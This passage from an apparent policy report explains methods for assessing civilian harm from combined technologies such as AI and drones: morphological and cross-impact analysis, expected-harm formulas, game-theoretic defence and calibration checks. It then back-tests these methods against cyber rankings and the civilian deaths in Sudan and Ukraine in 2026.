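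Brown and Cox therefore recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Their advice may matter more as AI makes it easier for attackers to investigate options before acting. A group that once had to commit to one plan could compare several, which would make its choice harder to predict from fixed probabilities.

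### Finding combinations worth modelling

An assessor must think of a combination before calculating its effect, and there are far too many combinations to consider one by one. The UK government study began with 46 emerging technologies, which can form 1,035 pairs or 15,180 groups of three. The researchers automated searches of Google Scholar to see which technologies appeared together most often, then used the results to help choose 11 pairs for closer study. This made the task manageable, but it favours combinations that academics already write about.

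Morphological analysis lists combinations systematically instead of relying on someone to think of each one. The assessor writes down the main features of a scenario, lists the possible values of each, and considers every combination. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen used the method for Norwegian defence planning with four features (actor, goal, method and means) and arrived at six classes of scenario, including terrorist attack and criminality.

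The assessor can shorten the list quickly by removing combinations that make no sense. Suppose the features are four kinds of actor, five kinds of civilian harm, and the 15 possible selections from AI, biotechnology, drones and data systems. That gives 300 combinations. If the assessor decides that an individual could not displace a population, that judgement removes 15 of them. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains that checking pairs like this also tests whether the assessor has defined the terms clearly. However, the assessor risks removing combinations that are merely unfamiliar. In 2019, for example, many people might have ruled out criminal organisations carrying out hundreds of drone attacks.

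Analysts use cross-impact analysis to examine how each development would affect the others. *Cross-Impact Method*, a history of the technique, reports that teachers used it as a classroom game in the 1970s, while researchers developed versions based on conditional probabilities. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a later version that doesn't require probabilities, in which analysts fill in a table with judgements about how strongly each development promotes or inhibits the others.

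In a simplified example with invented scores, positive numbers promote a development and negative ones inhibit it.

| If this is true | Effect on AI guidance of drones | Effect on heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders jam radio links heavily | +2 | |
| Drone pilots are scarce | +1 | 0 |
| Jamming equipment is cheap | 0 | +1 |
| AI guidance is widespread | | −2 |

In a future with all four developments, the total for AI guidance is +3, so its spread makes sense. The total for heavy jamming is −1, because jamming is less useful against drones that can steer themselves, so that future is unlikely to last. If defenders switch from heavy to light jamming, the total for AI guidance falls to +1 but stays positive, so a future with widespread guidance and light jamming is more stable. A chain of steps could not show this, because AI guidance and jamming affect each other.

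Once an assessor has a shorter list, they can use scenarios to work out what an actor would need at each stage, and experts can estimate the numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts make their own estimates, discuss them, and revise them privately, and then someone else combines the results. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single model.

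The researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities sent to one cyber security expert to test whether he was paying attention. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and his field has plenty of recorded attacks. The researchers also had AI models play the part of experts. The models' estimates followed trends similar to those of one of two human groups, but this does not show that the estimates were accurate.

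Even well-informed experts can be unable to give a useful estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, a hundredfold range for events that had already happened.

### What British experts could foresee

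*Securing converged technologies* (Dwyer and Brough, 2025), a study for the UK government, shows how hard it is to find new combinations of technologies by asking people. Dwyer and Brough interviewed 16 experts, mostly from cyber security, in January and February 2025. They also held a three-hour workshop with four others, who imagined futures 5, 10 and 15 years ahead.

The experts readily named single technologies, and some named pairs, but none named a group of three or more. Of the nine pairs, AI with quantum technology came up most often. Others included AI with biotechnology, AI with weapons, and quantum technology with facial recognition. None of the pairs linked weapons to data systems for finding people, although armies were already using that combination. All the technologies the experts named fell within areas that NATO had identified, and many of the experts cited official lists.

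They were more confident about what makes people adopt technologies, such as profit, rivalry between states and everyday convenience. Six used the smartphone as an example. One warned against "flat pack" futures, which assemble technologies without considering where people will use them. Another distinguished ordinary layering of technologies, whose effects simply add up, from combinations that create an additional, unforeseen risk.

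The study has limits. The researchers recruited all but one of the experts from their own contacts, the interviews lasted about an hour, and few of the experts worked outside cyber security. A group that included drone pilots, biologists and aid workers might have done better. Dwyer and Brough don't claim that their results apply to experts in general.

Still, the result is a good reason not to treat experts' silence as evidence that a combination is harmless. It also suggests that an assessor might do better to use morphological analysis first, to produce combinations of three or four technologies, and then ask experts what would prevent each combination from working. People may find it easier to criticise a specific proposal than to invent one. Dwyer and Brough recommend a long-term task force drawn from several fields, with a focus on technologies close to use.

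*Technology Trends Presentation* (Joinson, 2026) describes a newer, larger British exercise. As part of a wider study, CRANE, a cyber security research network, held workshops on AI with 21 people and on robotics and automation with 19. Participants worked through "what if" scenarios. The researchers later combined the findings, but holding separate workshops may have made participants less likely to consider AI and robots together.

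### Which combinations are documented

Some combinations have already caused harm. The UK government study cites Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010 and showed that hackers could attack industrial machinery. It also describes fraudsters who used AI to imitate executives' voices and authorise payments. In both cases, the attackers exploited an inadequately protected link between technologies.

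Several documented combinations of technologies now include drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukrainian forces had used AI software to coordinate groups of drones, with limited human oversight, for much of the previous year. This was the first known routine use of such swarms in combat. *Graph neural networks at war* (2026) describes how Israeli intelligence units study data from intercepted and captured drones, so a drone can be a source of information about an enemy's networks as well as a weapon.

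| Combination | What is documented | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI and drones | Coordinated swarms in Ukraine | Similar use by criminal groups, and the number of civilians killed because of AI |
| AI and data systems | Selection of military targets and of people for detention | How many of those people would have escaped harm without AI |
| Hacking, phone data and cameras | A cartel's surveillance of an official and the official's contacts | How often other groups do the same |
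| Cyber operations and drones | Intelligence from captured and intercepted drones | How much this changes the danger to civilians |
| AI and biotechnology | Tests on computers and trials with volunteers | Whether the combination would enable a successful attack |
| Quantum technology and facial recognition | Experts named the pair | Whether it would have a practical use |

Evidence that technologies have been combined doesn't show that the combination is worse for civilians than the same technologies used separately. The Ukrainian swarms show that AI can coordinate drones in combat, but to judge what the AI added, an assessor would need to know how the same units performed without it. One army's success also doesn't mean that others can copy it.

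The least documented combinations could be the most harmful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* started with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and mostly kept those with historical precedents. It acknowledges that this favours familiar scenarios, but defends the choice on the grounds that it looks only 12 months ahead. That seems reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model. A government planning hospitals or water supplies for the next decade should keep more of the unfamiliar scenarios, labelled as conjecture.

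### Whether anyone can estimate the interactions

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the values to put into it. With four technologies, there are four separate effects and 11 possible interactions: six between pairs, four within groups of three, and one among all four. Estimating these 15 effects from past attacks would require many more than 15 comparable cases, including some in which actors used each technology alone. There are no cases for most of the combinations. The OECD similarly warns about statistical analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators.

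The objection is valid for that method, because a statistical model fitted to a few famous attacks would produce precise but almost meaningless figures. Adding an interaction score to an index because two technologies sound dangerous together would be no better.

Adding separate scores for technologies assumes that they don't interact, which is clearly wrong for a project with several necessary steps. A drone can't fly without a battery, for example. An assessor can often work out without statistics, from the engineering and the way the project is organised, which inputs are necessary, which can replace each other, and which depend on the same people. Data are then needed only for the individual steps, where there is usually more evidence.

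Experiments can measure some interactions directly. Researchers would divide volunteers into four groups, giving them neither tool, one tool, the other tool, or both:

Interaction = (result with both − result with the first only) − (result with the second only − result with neither)

With the figures from the four-step project, this is (0.06 − 0.03) − (0.02 − 0.01), or 0.02. Such trials would be expensive, because measuring an interaction takes about four times as many people as measuring one tool's effect equally precisely in an ordinary two-group trial. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which had 153 participants, would need about 612. Tests of AI agents on computers are much cheaper to repeat, so researchers could start there.

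Where experiments are impossible, the assessor can test a range of values. Suppose multiplication gives a 0.06 chance of success, but the true chance could be anywhere from half to three times that, because the two technologies could interfere with each other or work unusually well together. The range is then 0.03 to 0.18. A government that would act on any chance above 0.02 should act, and more research on the interaction would not change its decision. If it would act only above 0.1, the assessor has to say that the answer is unknown.

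## From capacity to expected harm

An estimate of capacity is not yet a forecast. A group that could carry out an attack may never try, or it may try and fail, and a successful attack may hurt two people or two thousand. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula that gives each of these possibilities its own term:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often an actor tries, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a success causes. Suppose a group makes two attempts a year, each with the 0.06 chance of success worked out earlier for a four-step project, and a success causes 50 casualties on average. The expected harm is 2 × 0.06 × 50, or 6 casualties a year. A group with the same capacity that tries once in ten years has an expected harm of 0.3 casualties a year.

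"Expected" means the average over a very long time, and few individual years will be close to it. If the attempts are independent, both fail in about 88% of years and nobody is hurt. The chance of ten years in a row without a success is 29%. After such a decade, an official who had read "6 casualties a year" might dismiss the estimate even if it was exactly right.

### Rare attacks that cause most of the harm

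The average severity can be just as misleading. Suppose 95% of successful attacks cause 10 casualties and the other 5% cause 810. The average is still 50 (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 810), so the expected harm is still 6 casualties a year. But 81% of that harm comes from the rare attacks, and no attack causes close to 50 casualties. A hospital that prepared for 50 would have far more beds than it needed after most attacks, but nowhere near enough after the rare ones.

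Past attacks may not reveal the problem. A record of 20 successful attacks has a 36% chance of including no large ones. An assessor using such a record would estimate an average severity of 10 and an expected harm of 1.2 a year, a fifth of the true figure. If the record instead contained five attacks, one of them large, the estimate would be about 20 a year.

Rare large attacks can also change which defence is best. Halving the number of attempts would cut the expected harm from 6 to 3. Limiting the largest attacks to 210 casualties would cut it to 2.4, even though it would affect only 1 in 20 successful attacks.

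British officials plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This is more useful to a hospital than an average, but the scenario depends heavily on what officials count as extreme. If they excluded the worst 5% of successful attacks in the example, they would plan for 10 casualties and ignore most of the expected harm.

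### Smaller wars and catastrophic terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues used the formula in August 2026 to examine whether smaller wars will increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. They count any war that is not between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and fighting with armed groups. They cite the Global Terrorism Index, which found that 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, where attacks are five to six times as deadly as in peaceful countries. But these figures cover all terrorism, and nearly all of it is far from catastrophic.

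The researchers examine three ways smaller wars could matter. The first is that people learn to use weapons in a war zone and take the skill elsewhere, or that states pass weapons and training to groups they sponsor. One example is the growth in Mexican cartels' drone attacks. The researchers also cite research finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home and joined a plot, but that those plots were more likely to kill someone. This fits the researchers' view that war experience improves attacks more than it increases their number.

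The second pathway is planning with AI. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informer. Several attackers and plotters used AI for planning in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective.

The third is coordination, in which AI helps groups find partners and work together. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied forces. The researchers think AI might let other states do this faster, but they have no example of it happening.

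The table shows how likely they think it is that each term will rise, first in the near term and then as AI advances.

| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning with AI | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
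| Coordination with AI | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
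| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and a figure like 55% would look too precise. They rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the information and analysis and on how complex and changeable the situation is. For example, an analyst might give a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two unfamiliar football teams winning, but would have high confidence only in the estimate for the coin.

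The percentages in Kempkey and colleagues' assessment are the chance that a term rises by any amount. A "highly likely" increase in the success rate could be from 0.06 to 0.061 or to 0.3. In the earlier example, expected harm would then be 6.1 or 30 casualties a year. Multiplying the judgements in the table therefore doesn't give a figure for expected harm, and the researchers warn readers not to assume that the effects are large. They conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism if armed groups also get access to capable AI, but they don't forecast when groups might get it.

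The researchers admit that they leave out interactions between the pathways. Experienced fighters might get more out of an AI planner than novices do, in which case judging the two pathways separately would understate the danger. But the spread of AI drives several pathways at once, so separate judgements could also count the same trend twice. They don't estimate which error is larger.

Their breakdown is still useful for deciding what to monitor. If war experience mainly raises the success rate, for instance, a police force that counts only plots will not notice the change.

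The British scale is too coarse for rare disasters. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack with 810 casualties in a given year is about 0.6%, which counts as a "remote chance". A 0.006% chance would also be called "remote", although the expected harm would be a hundred times lower. The National Risk Register suits such events better because it divides likelihoods below 5% into three bands, the lowest of which is under 0.2%. It assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, since malicious threats can change faster. For a rare event that could hurt many people, an assessor should give a numerical range along with the phrase.

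### How vulnerability changes the harm

The expected harm formula closely resembles the familiar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, with the attempt rate in place of threat, the success rate in place of vulnerability, and severity in place of consequence. But civilians' vulnerability affects severity as well as the success rate. Two invented cities, attacked by the same actor with the same drones, show how much difference this can make.

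| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 100 | 100 |
| Drones that air defences stop | 80 | 20 |
| Casualties, at two per drone that gets through | 40 | 160 |
| Share of casualties who die | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths | 2 | 32 |
| People without water for ten days | 0 | 300,000 |

City B has four times as many casualties because its air defences are weaker, and a larger share of them die because its hospitals are worse. Its waterworks also has no backup generators. The attacker has the same capacity in both cases but kills sixteen times as many people in City B.

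The same improvement in defence reduces casualties by a larger share where defences are already strong. Stopping ten more drones would halve the casualties in City A, where 20 get through, but reduce them by only an eighth in City B, where 80 do.

Disease surveillance helps by allowing an earlier response. If cases double every four days, noticing the outbreak eight days sooner means the response begins with a quarter as many cases. This is true whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so health officials can justify spending on surveillance without estimating anyone's intent.

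Backup services matter because one failure can quickly cause others. The guide to the National Risk Register warns that a total failure of Britain's electricity network would rapidly disrupt water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. In 2026, officials also raised their impact score for a loss of drinking water to the highest level, after finding that such a loss would affect essential services much more than they had thought. Hospitals and care homes might stay open with tankers or bottled water, but an outage that affected hundreds of thousands of people or lasted for weeks could overwhelm the usual response.

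Natural disasters provide evidence of such effects. The National Academies describe a 1998 ice storm in eastern Canada that had only a moderate direct economic impact but catastrophic indirect effects. The blackout that followed disrupted transport and water for weeks.

The National Academies' committee said that vulnerability includes at least people's exposure to a danger, their ability to cope with it and their longer-term adaptation. In 2010 it criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for concentrating on the physical security of individual sites, such as fences, gates and lighting. A better fence around a hospital would not protect the distant power station it depends on. Vulnerability can also vary greatly within a city, because people who are poor or in frail health may find it harder to leave or recover.

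### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works fairly well for floods. An engineer can estimate how often a river will reach a certain height, how likely the flood wall is to fail at that height, and how much damage the water would then do. The engineer can check the results against records of past floods, and the chance of high water does not depend on where the wall is weak. The factors can still affect each other. A better wall may encourage people to build houses behind it, which increases the damage if it fails.

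The committee concluded that the product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, partly because the factors are seldom independent. In principle, analysts could still multiply the factors if they estimated each one for given values of the others. But the product can't easily represent feedback, in which a defender's choice about one factor leads an attacker to change another.

Among several further objections, Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that adding the scores of individual targets may not give their combined risk. A town's two bridges might each have a low score because people could use one if the other fell, but the sum of the scores would miss the harm from losing both.

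Cox also objected that the scores do not show where money would prevent the most casualties. Suppose one site has an expected 100 casualties a year and another has 20. If £1 million would prevent one casualty at the first site and ten at the second, the defender should spend it on the second, despite its lower score. Another objection was that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are inherently subjective and ambiguous.

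The most serious objection is that attackers adapt to defences. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Keeping the ranking secret would prevent this, but an attacker might still know other things that the defender doesn't.

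In Brown and Cox's best example, a defender has records of two types of attack and can defend against only one. The defender doesn't know that some of the attackers were much better trained than others.

| Attackers | Success rate for type A | Success rate for type B |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

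Type B works better for both groups. Type A has a higher overall success rate only because well-trained attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the last row, where type A seems to succeed four times as often, will defend against type A. If that defence drives attackers to type B, the success rate will roughly double within each group. The defender's figures were accurate, but they reflected attackers' past choices, which the defence would change.

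According to Brown and Cox, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) described expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell later replied to the criticism by saying that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They are right, but this doesn't make every estimate useless. Analysts often know something about what a group wants and which targets it can reach, and a government with a limited budget has to compare targets somehow.

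The objection about adaptation is much weaker for mistakes such as the strike on the school in Minab, because nobody adapts an out-of-date military record to get around defences.

### Allowing for attackers who adapt

Cox's alternative comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else will do. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm.

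Suppose the group in the first example can attack either a market or a station. A successful attack on either would cause 50 casualties, and the group always chooses the one where it is more likely to succeed. The defender has one team of guards.

| Guards | Chance of success at market | Chance of success at station | Group attacks | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.05 | Market | 6 |
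| All at market | 0.02 | 0.05 | Station | 5 |
| All at station | 0.06 | 0.01 | Market | 6 |
| Half at each | 0.04 | 0.03 | Market | 4 |

An assessor who assumed the group would always attack the market would send all the guards there and expect 2 casualties a year. But the group would switch to the station, so the true figure would be 5. Dividing the guards is better, although it leaves the market less well protected.

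The answer depends on the group's aims. If the group wanted revenge on the market's traders, it would not switch targets, and the defender should send every guard to the market. Game theory therefore still requires a judgement about intent, as well as an estimate of what the attacker knows.

Defenders can avoid some of this guesswork by asking which losses a system could withstand. For a power network, Brown and Cox argue that the important question is whether an attack on one substation could cause a widespread blackout. Analysts can look for the most damaging combination of failures and then find the backup equipment that would reduce the damage most. They don't need to forecast who will attack, and the same equipment helps after a storm. The National Academies report that students at the US Naval Postgraduate School have done more than 100 such studies of infrastructure networks using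 public data and ordinary office software.

Using ranges instead of single numbers also improves the estimate. If the group makes 1 to 4 attempts a year, with a success rate of 0.03 to 0.18 and a severity of 20 to 100 casualties, the expected harm is 0.6 to 72 casualties a year. The extremes are unlikely if the three terms vary independently, but more plausible if one cause, such as a new sponsor, could raise all three.

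A single number would hide the uncertainty that this wide range shows. The committee noted that even well-established assessments of natural and industrial hazards can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more.

An example that Homeland Security officials showed the committee illustrates false precision. Using made-up data for part of Chicago, the officials described a rise in a security index from 52.48 to 68.78 as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether that meant 31% fewer casualties, smaller financial losses or something else. It also noted that if each score could be wrong by 20%, the first might be 63 and the second 55, so security could have fallen.

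Assessors can also use the formula as a checklist, without multiplying anything. They ask whether the actor will try, what might stop it, who would be hurt, how well those people could cope, and what the actor would do if defences improved. Writing down an answer to each question makes it easier to see gaps that a score can obscure. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant in its security grant formula, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. Since vulnerability never varied and threat counted for only 20% of most scores, the formula came close to ranking places by population.

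A checklist doesn't show how much to spend, so it can't replace calculation where good data exist. For rare attacks by adaptive enemies, a checklist and a few calculations with wide ranges seem to reflect the uncertainty better than a single score.

### Separate scores for deaths, persecution and lost services

The severity term has so far covered only casualties, but a single actor may kill some people, detain others and cut off water to many more. Combining these harms in one number requires deciding how much weight to give each.

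An armed group might kill six people a year, while a ministry kills two and detains 3,000 because of their religion. If the assessor treats 1,000 detentions as equal to one death, the ministry scores 5 and the group scores 6. If 100 detentions equal one death, the ministry scores 32 and the group still scores 6. The ranking therefore depends on how the assessor weighs detention against death, which is a moral judgement that data on the two actors cannot settle.

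The British government has changed how it combines different harms into one score. An older edition of its risk register, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, scored deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact from 0 to 5, then took the average. An emergency that scored 5 for social disruption and 0 for everything else would have had an overall impact of 1. The 2026 register has seven dimensions of impact, and the most severe consequences determine the overall score. The same emergency would now score 5, but so would one that scored 5 on every dimension. An assessor can show both how severe the worst harm is and how many kinds of harm are severe by publishing the separate scores.

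Persecution needs its own score because it may not fit any of the usual categories. The register's seven dimensions are human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, includes deaths, casualties, evacuation and shelter under human welfare. These measures would count many people who fled an attack, but might miss someone whom the police held for a year without physical injury. That omission is understandable in a register of national emergencies, but it would be serious in an assessment of a government that uses data systems against its own citizens.

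The National Academies found similar gaps in the United States. None of the Homeland Security consequence analyses that their committee saw covered all the major effects of a terrorist attack. One programme for chemical plants appeared to judge consequences by casualties alone and leave out economic losses.

Different harms also need different units. An assessor can report deaths and injuries per year, but a loss of water is better measured in person-days, the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days it lasts. In the earlier example, City B lost 3 million person-days of water. For detention, the assessor needs both the number of people held and the length of time, because detaining 3,000 people overnight does much less harm than detaining them for five years.

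An attempt rate may not suit every actor. An armed group makes separate attempts that succeed or fail, but a ministry with a working database may detain people every day. For the ministry, the assessor should instead estimate how many people it detains each month and how quickly that number could grow.

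## Testing assessments against the record

An estimate of deaths, detentions or days without water can be badly wrong even when the formulas are right. Assessors can look for errors by using their method to predict events that have already happened, comparing their probabilities with how often the predicted events occur, changing the weights to see how much the results change, and asking someone else to assess the same actor.

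### Predicting events that have already happened

To back-test a method, the assessor picks a cut-off date, such as the end of 2022, and forecasts events in the following years using only what people knew by that date. The assessor then compares the forecasts with what happened.

The test has to include countries that did not suffer heavy civilian losses. Suppose a method flags 40 of 150 countries, and eight countries later suffer such losses, six of them on the list. The method caught three quarters of the disasters, but 34 of its 40 warnings were false. To judge this result, the assessor needs to compare it with that of a simple rule, such as listing the 40 countries with the most civilian deaths in the previous year. If that list would also have caught six, the more complicated method predicted no better than the simple rule.

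Later knowledge is hard to keep out of these tests. The UN's count of civilian deaths in Ukraine for July 2025 rose by 9% over the following year, so an assessor should use the figures as they stood at the cut-off date. Researchers have begun using AI models in place of expert panels. A model prompted to forecast as an analyst in 2022 may have been trained on text about 2023, in which case a good forecast would be weak evidence of its predictive ability.

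### Checking probabilities

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. In the invented example below, 10 of 100 countries suffer a major drone attack on civilians in a given year. Two of the forecasters pick out the same 20 countries, which include eight of the 10 that are attacked.

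| Forecaster | Chance given to the 20 countries | Chance given to the other 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Informed | 40% | 2.5% | 0.07 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0% | 0.12 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall but doesn't help anyone decide where to send air defences. The overconfident forecaster picked the same countries as the informed one but got the worst score because the probabilities were far too extreme.

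Calibration is much harder to check for rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack were 10% a year, there would be only about a 7% chance of going 25 years without one. At 1% a year, that chance would be 78%, and at 0.1%, 98%. Twenty-five years without such an attack is therefore good evidence against the highest estimate, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two, even though expected harm is ten times higher at 1% than at 0.1%.

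Assessors can get more practice on smaller questions that can be answered within months. For example, outside forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. Results on a few dozen such questions would start to show how well calibrated the forecasters are, which a single wrong forecast can't do.

### Changing the weights and the guesses

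Suppose an assessor scores two actors out of 10 for the harm they could do by three separate means. Actor X scores 8 for drones, 3 for data systems and 1 for cyberattacks. Actor Y scores 3, 8 and 3. With equal weights, Y leads by 4.7 to 4. If the assessor raises the weight on drones and divides the rest equally, X overtakes Y once drones count for more than 41% of the total. If any drone weight from 20% to 60% is equally reasonable, X ranks first in 47% of cases, so the scores give little basis for ranking either actor above the other.

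The same test is useful when data are missing. In the 2022 edition of the Belfer cyber index, Voo and colleagues had to estimate the surveillance indicator for seven countries. Six of them (Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine) ranked in the top ten for monitoring domestic groups. The ranks also depend on other indicators, so they may be about right, but readers should be able to see how much they change when the estimates do.

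Adding an objective to an index also changes the weights, because that objective previously had a weight of zero. Iran rose from 22nd to 10th between the 2020 and 2022 editions, partly because the team began scoring operations that make money, where Iran came third. Ukraine rose from 29th to 12th, mostly because its intent rank rose from 21st to sixth. Changes this large in two years are a reason not to rely on an actor's exact rank.

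### Agreement between assessors

If two teams assess the same actor separately and reach very different results, at least one of them is wrong. Simple agreement can be misleading, however. Suppose two assessors each sort 100 armed groups and each label 10 of them dangerous. They agree on 90 groups, which sounds impressive, but they would agree on about 82 if they had picked their 10 at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

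Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two assessors agree on only five of the groups that either calls dangerous.

High agreement doesn't prove that anyone is right. Two teams that read the same false report will agree with each other, so each should list its sources as well as its scores.

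### The cyber rankings and the deaths of 2026

The cyber rankings are easy to test against the record because the ranks were set years before the civilian deaths of 2026. Sudan is not among the 30 countries in the 2022 Belfer index or the 25 in the two IISS volumes. The Belfer index also leaves out Mexico, where cartels had carried out hundreds of drone attacks. Even if it had included Sudan, the index would have ignored the Rapid Support Forces, because it scores governments.

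| Recorded harm in 2026 | Civilian deaths | Those responsible | Belfer rank in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes in Sudan, January to October | More than 1,630 | Army and Rapid Support Forces | Not ranked |
| Short-range drones in Ukraine, January to October without August | At least 684 | Probably Russia for the most part | Russia 3rd |
| Strike on the school in Minab, Iran | 156 by one count | United States | 1st |

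As a warning, the ranking was right about Russia and the United States. But the UK, Australia and the Netherlands ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, and none of them is responsible for any of the deaths in the table. The match between rank and deaths at the top of the list may exist only because powerful states tend to have both good cyber units and large armed forces.

The score for destroying or disabling infrastructure, which seems closest to physical harm, matches the record little better. The United States and Russia were near the top, but China and Vietnam were also in the top ten, and neither caused any of these deaths. Russia's score gave no sign that small drones with live cameras would become one of the main dangers to Ukrainian civilians.

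The surveillance ranking seems to match the record better, since it put China first and China has used data systems to detain people on a huge scale. But most of the evidence from Xinjiang dates from before 2020, so the ranking described something that had already happened.

Three cases are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the Sudanese figures don't separate the two sides. The Belfer team never offered the index as a forecast of civilian deaths, so the results mainly show how it performs when people use it as one.

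Official assessments can have the same blind spot. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) discusses Somalia and Mali, but not Sudan, in the Africa section of its *Annual Threat Assessment*. That is a reasonable choice for a report on threats to the United States, but someone deciding which civilians are in most danger would need a different document.

### What a wider model could have known in 2022

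A model that covered armed groups, drones and civilians' vulnerability would at least have included Sudan. By the end of 2022, an assessor could have known that the Rapid Support Forces had grown out of militias accused of atrocities in Darfur and had joined the army in seizing power in 2021. The model could plausibly have rated the danger as high, because Sudan had two large armed forces, a record of violence against civilians and weak public services.

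Such an assessment would probably have been wrong about the weapon. Short-range drones caused very few casualties in Ukraine in 2022, and the equipment of Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces would have given an assessor little reason to expect strikes on power stations across 11 states. Mexican cartels carried out 233 drone attacks that year, which suggested that such weapons could spread quickly, but an assessor would have needed some imagination to apply that lesson to the Rapid Support Forces. Even so, a warning about the right country but the wrong weapon would have been useful, because hospitals need generators whatever cuts off their electricity.

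Sudan is in the test because so many people died there, and choosing it in hindsight makes the result look better than it should. A fair test would include every country that had rival armed forces, a recent coup and fragile hospitals in 2022, and some of those countries have had no comparable war since. A model that rated them all as highly dangerous would have given several false alarms for each correct warning.

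The choice of technologies may also reflect hindsight. An assessor in 2022 might have given quantum computers or fake videos the same weight as drones, which seem an obvious choice now that they have killed thousands of civilians. Biotechnology has added nothing to the civilian tolls in Ukraine or Sudan, so a model that gave it a quarter of the total weight would do better in a back-test if it were removed. But removing it could make the model worse, because the record may be too short to include a rare catastrophe.

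A wider model would therefore probably have beaten the cyber rankings on Sudan, but this would have been easy because they left the country out. It is much less certain that it would have beaten a simple list of unstable countries. The cleanest test would be to publish forecasts now for the next few years, with the weights, outcomes and sources of casualty data fixed in advance.

### The overestimates after 2001

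A model can also fail by predicting harm that never comes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction. That autumn, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The CIA then learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed around 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

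Terrorists achieved far less with these weapons. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters were the work of one man, a weapons researcher employed by the American government. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, said the explosions killed people but the chemical did not. ISIS later had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons also remained crude. In 2016, a single gunman with no training from any group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the letters killed.

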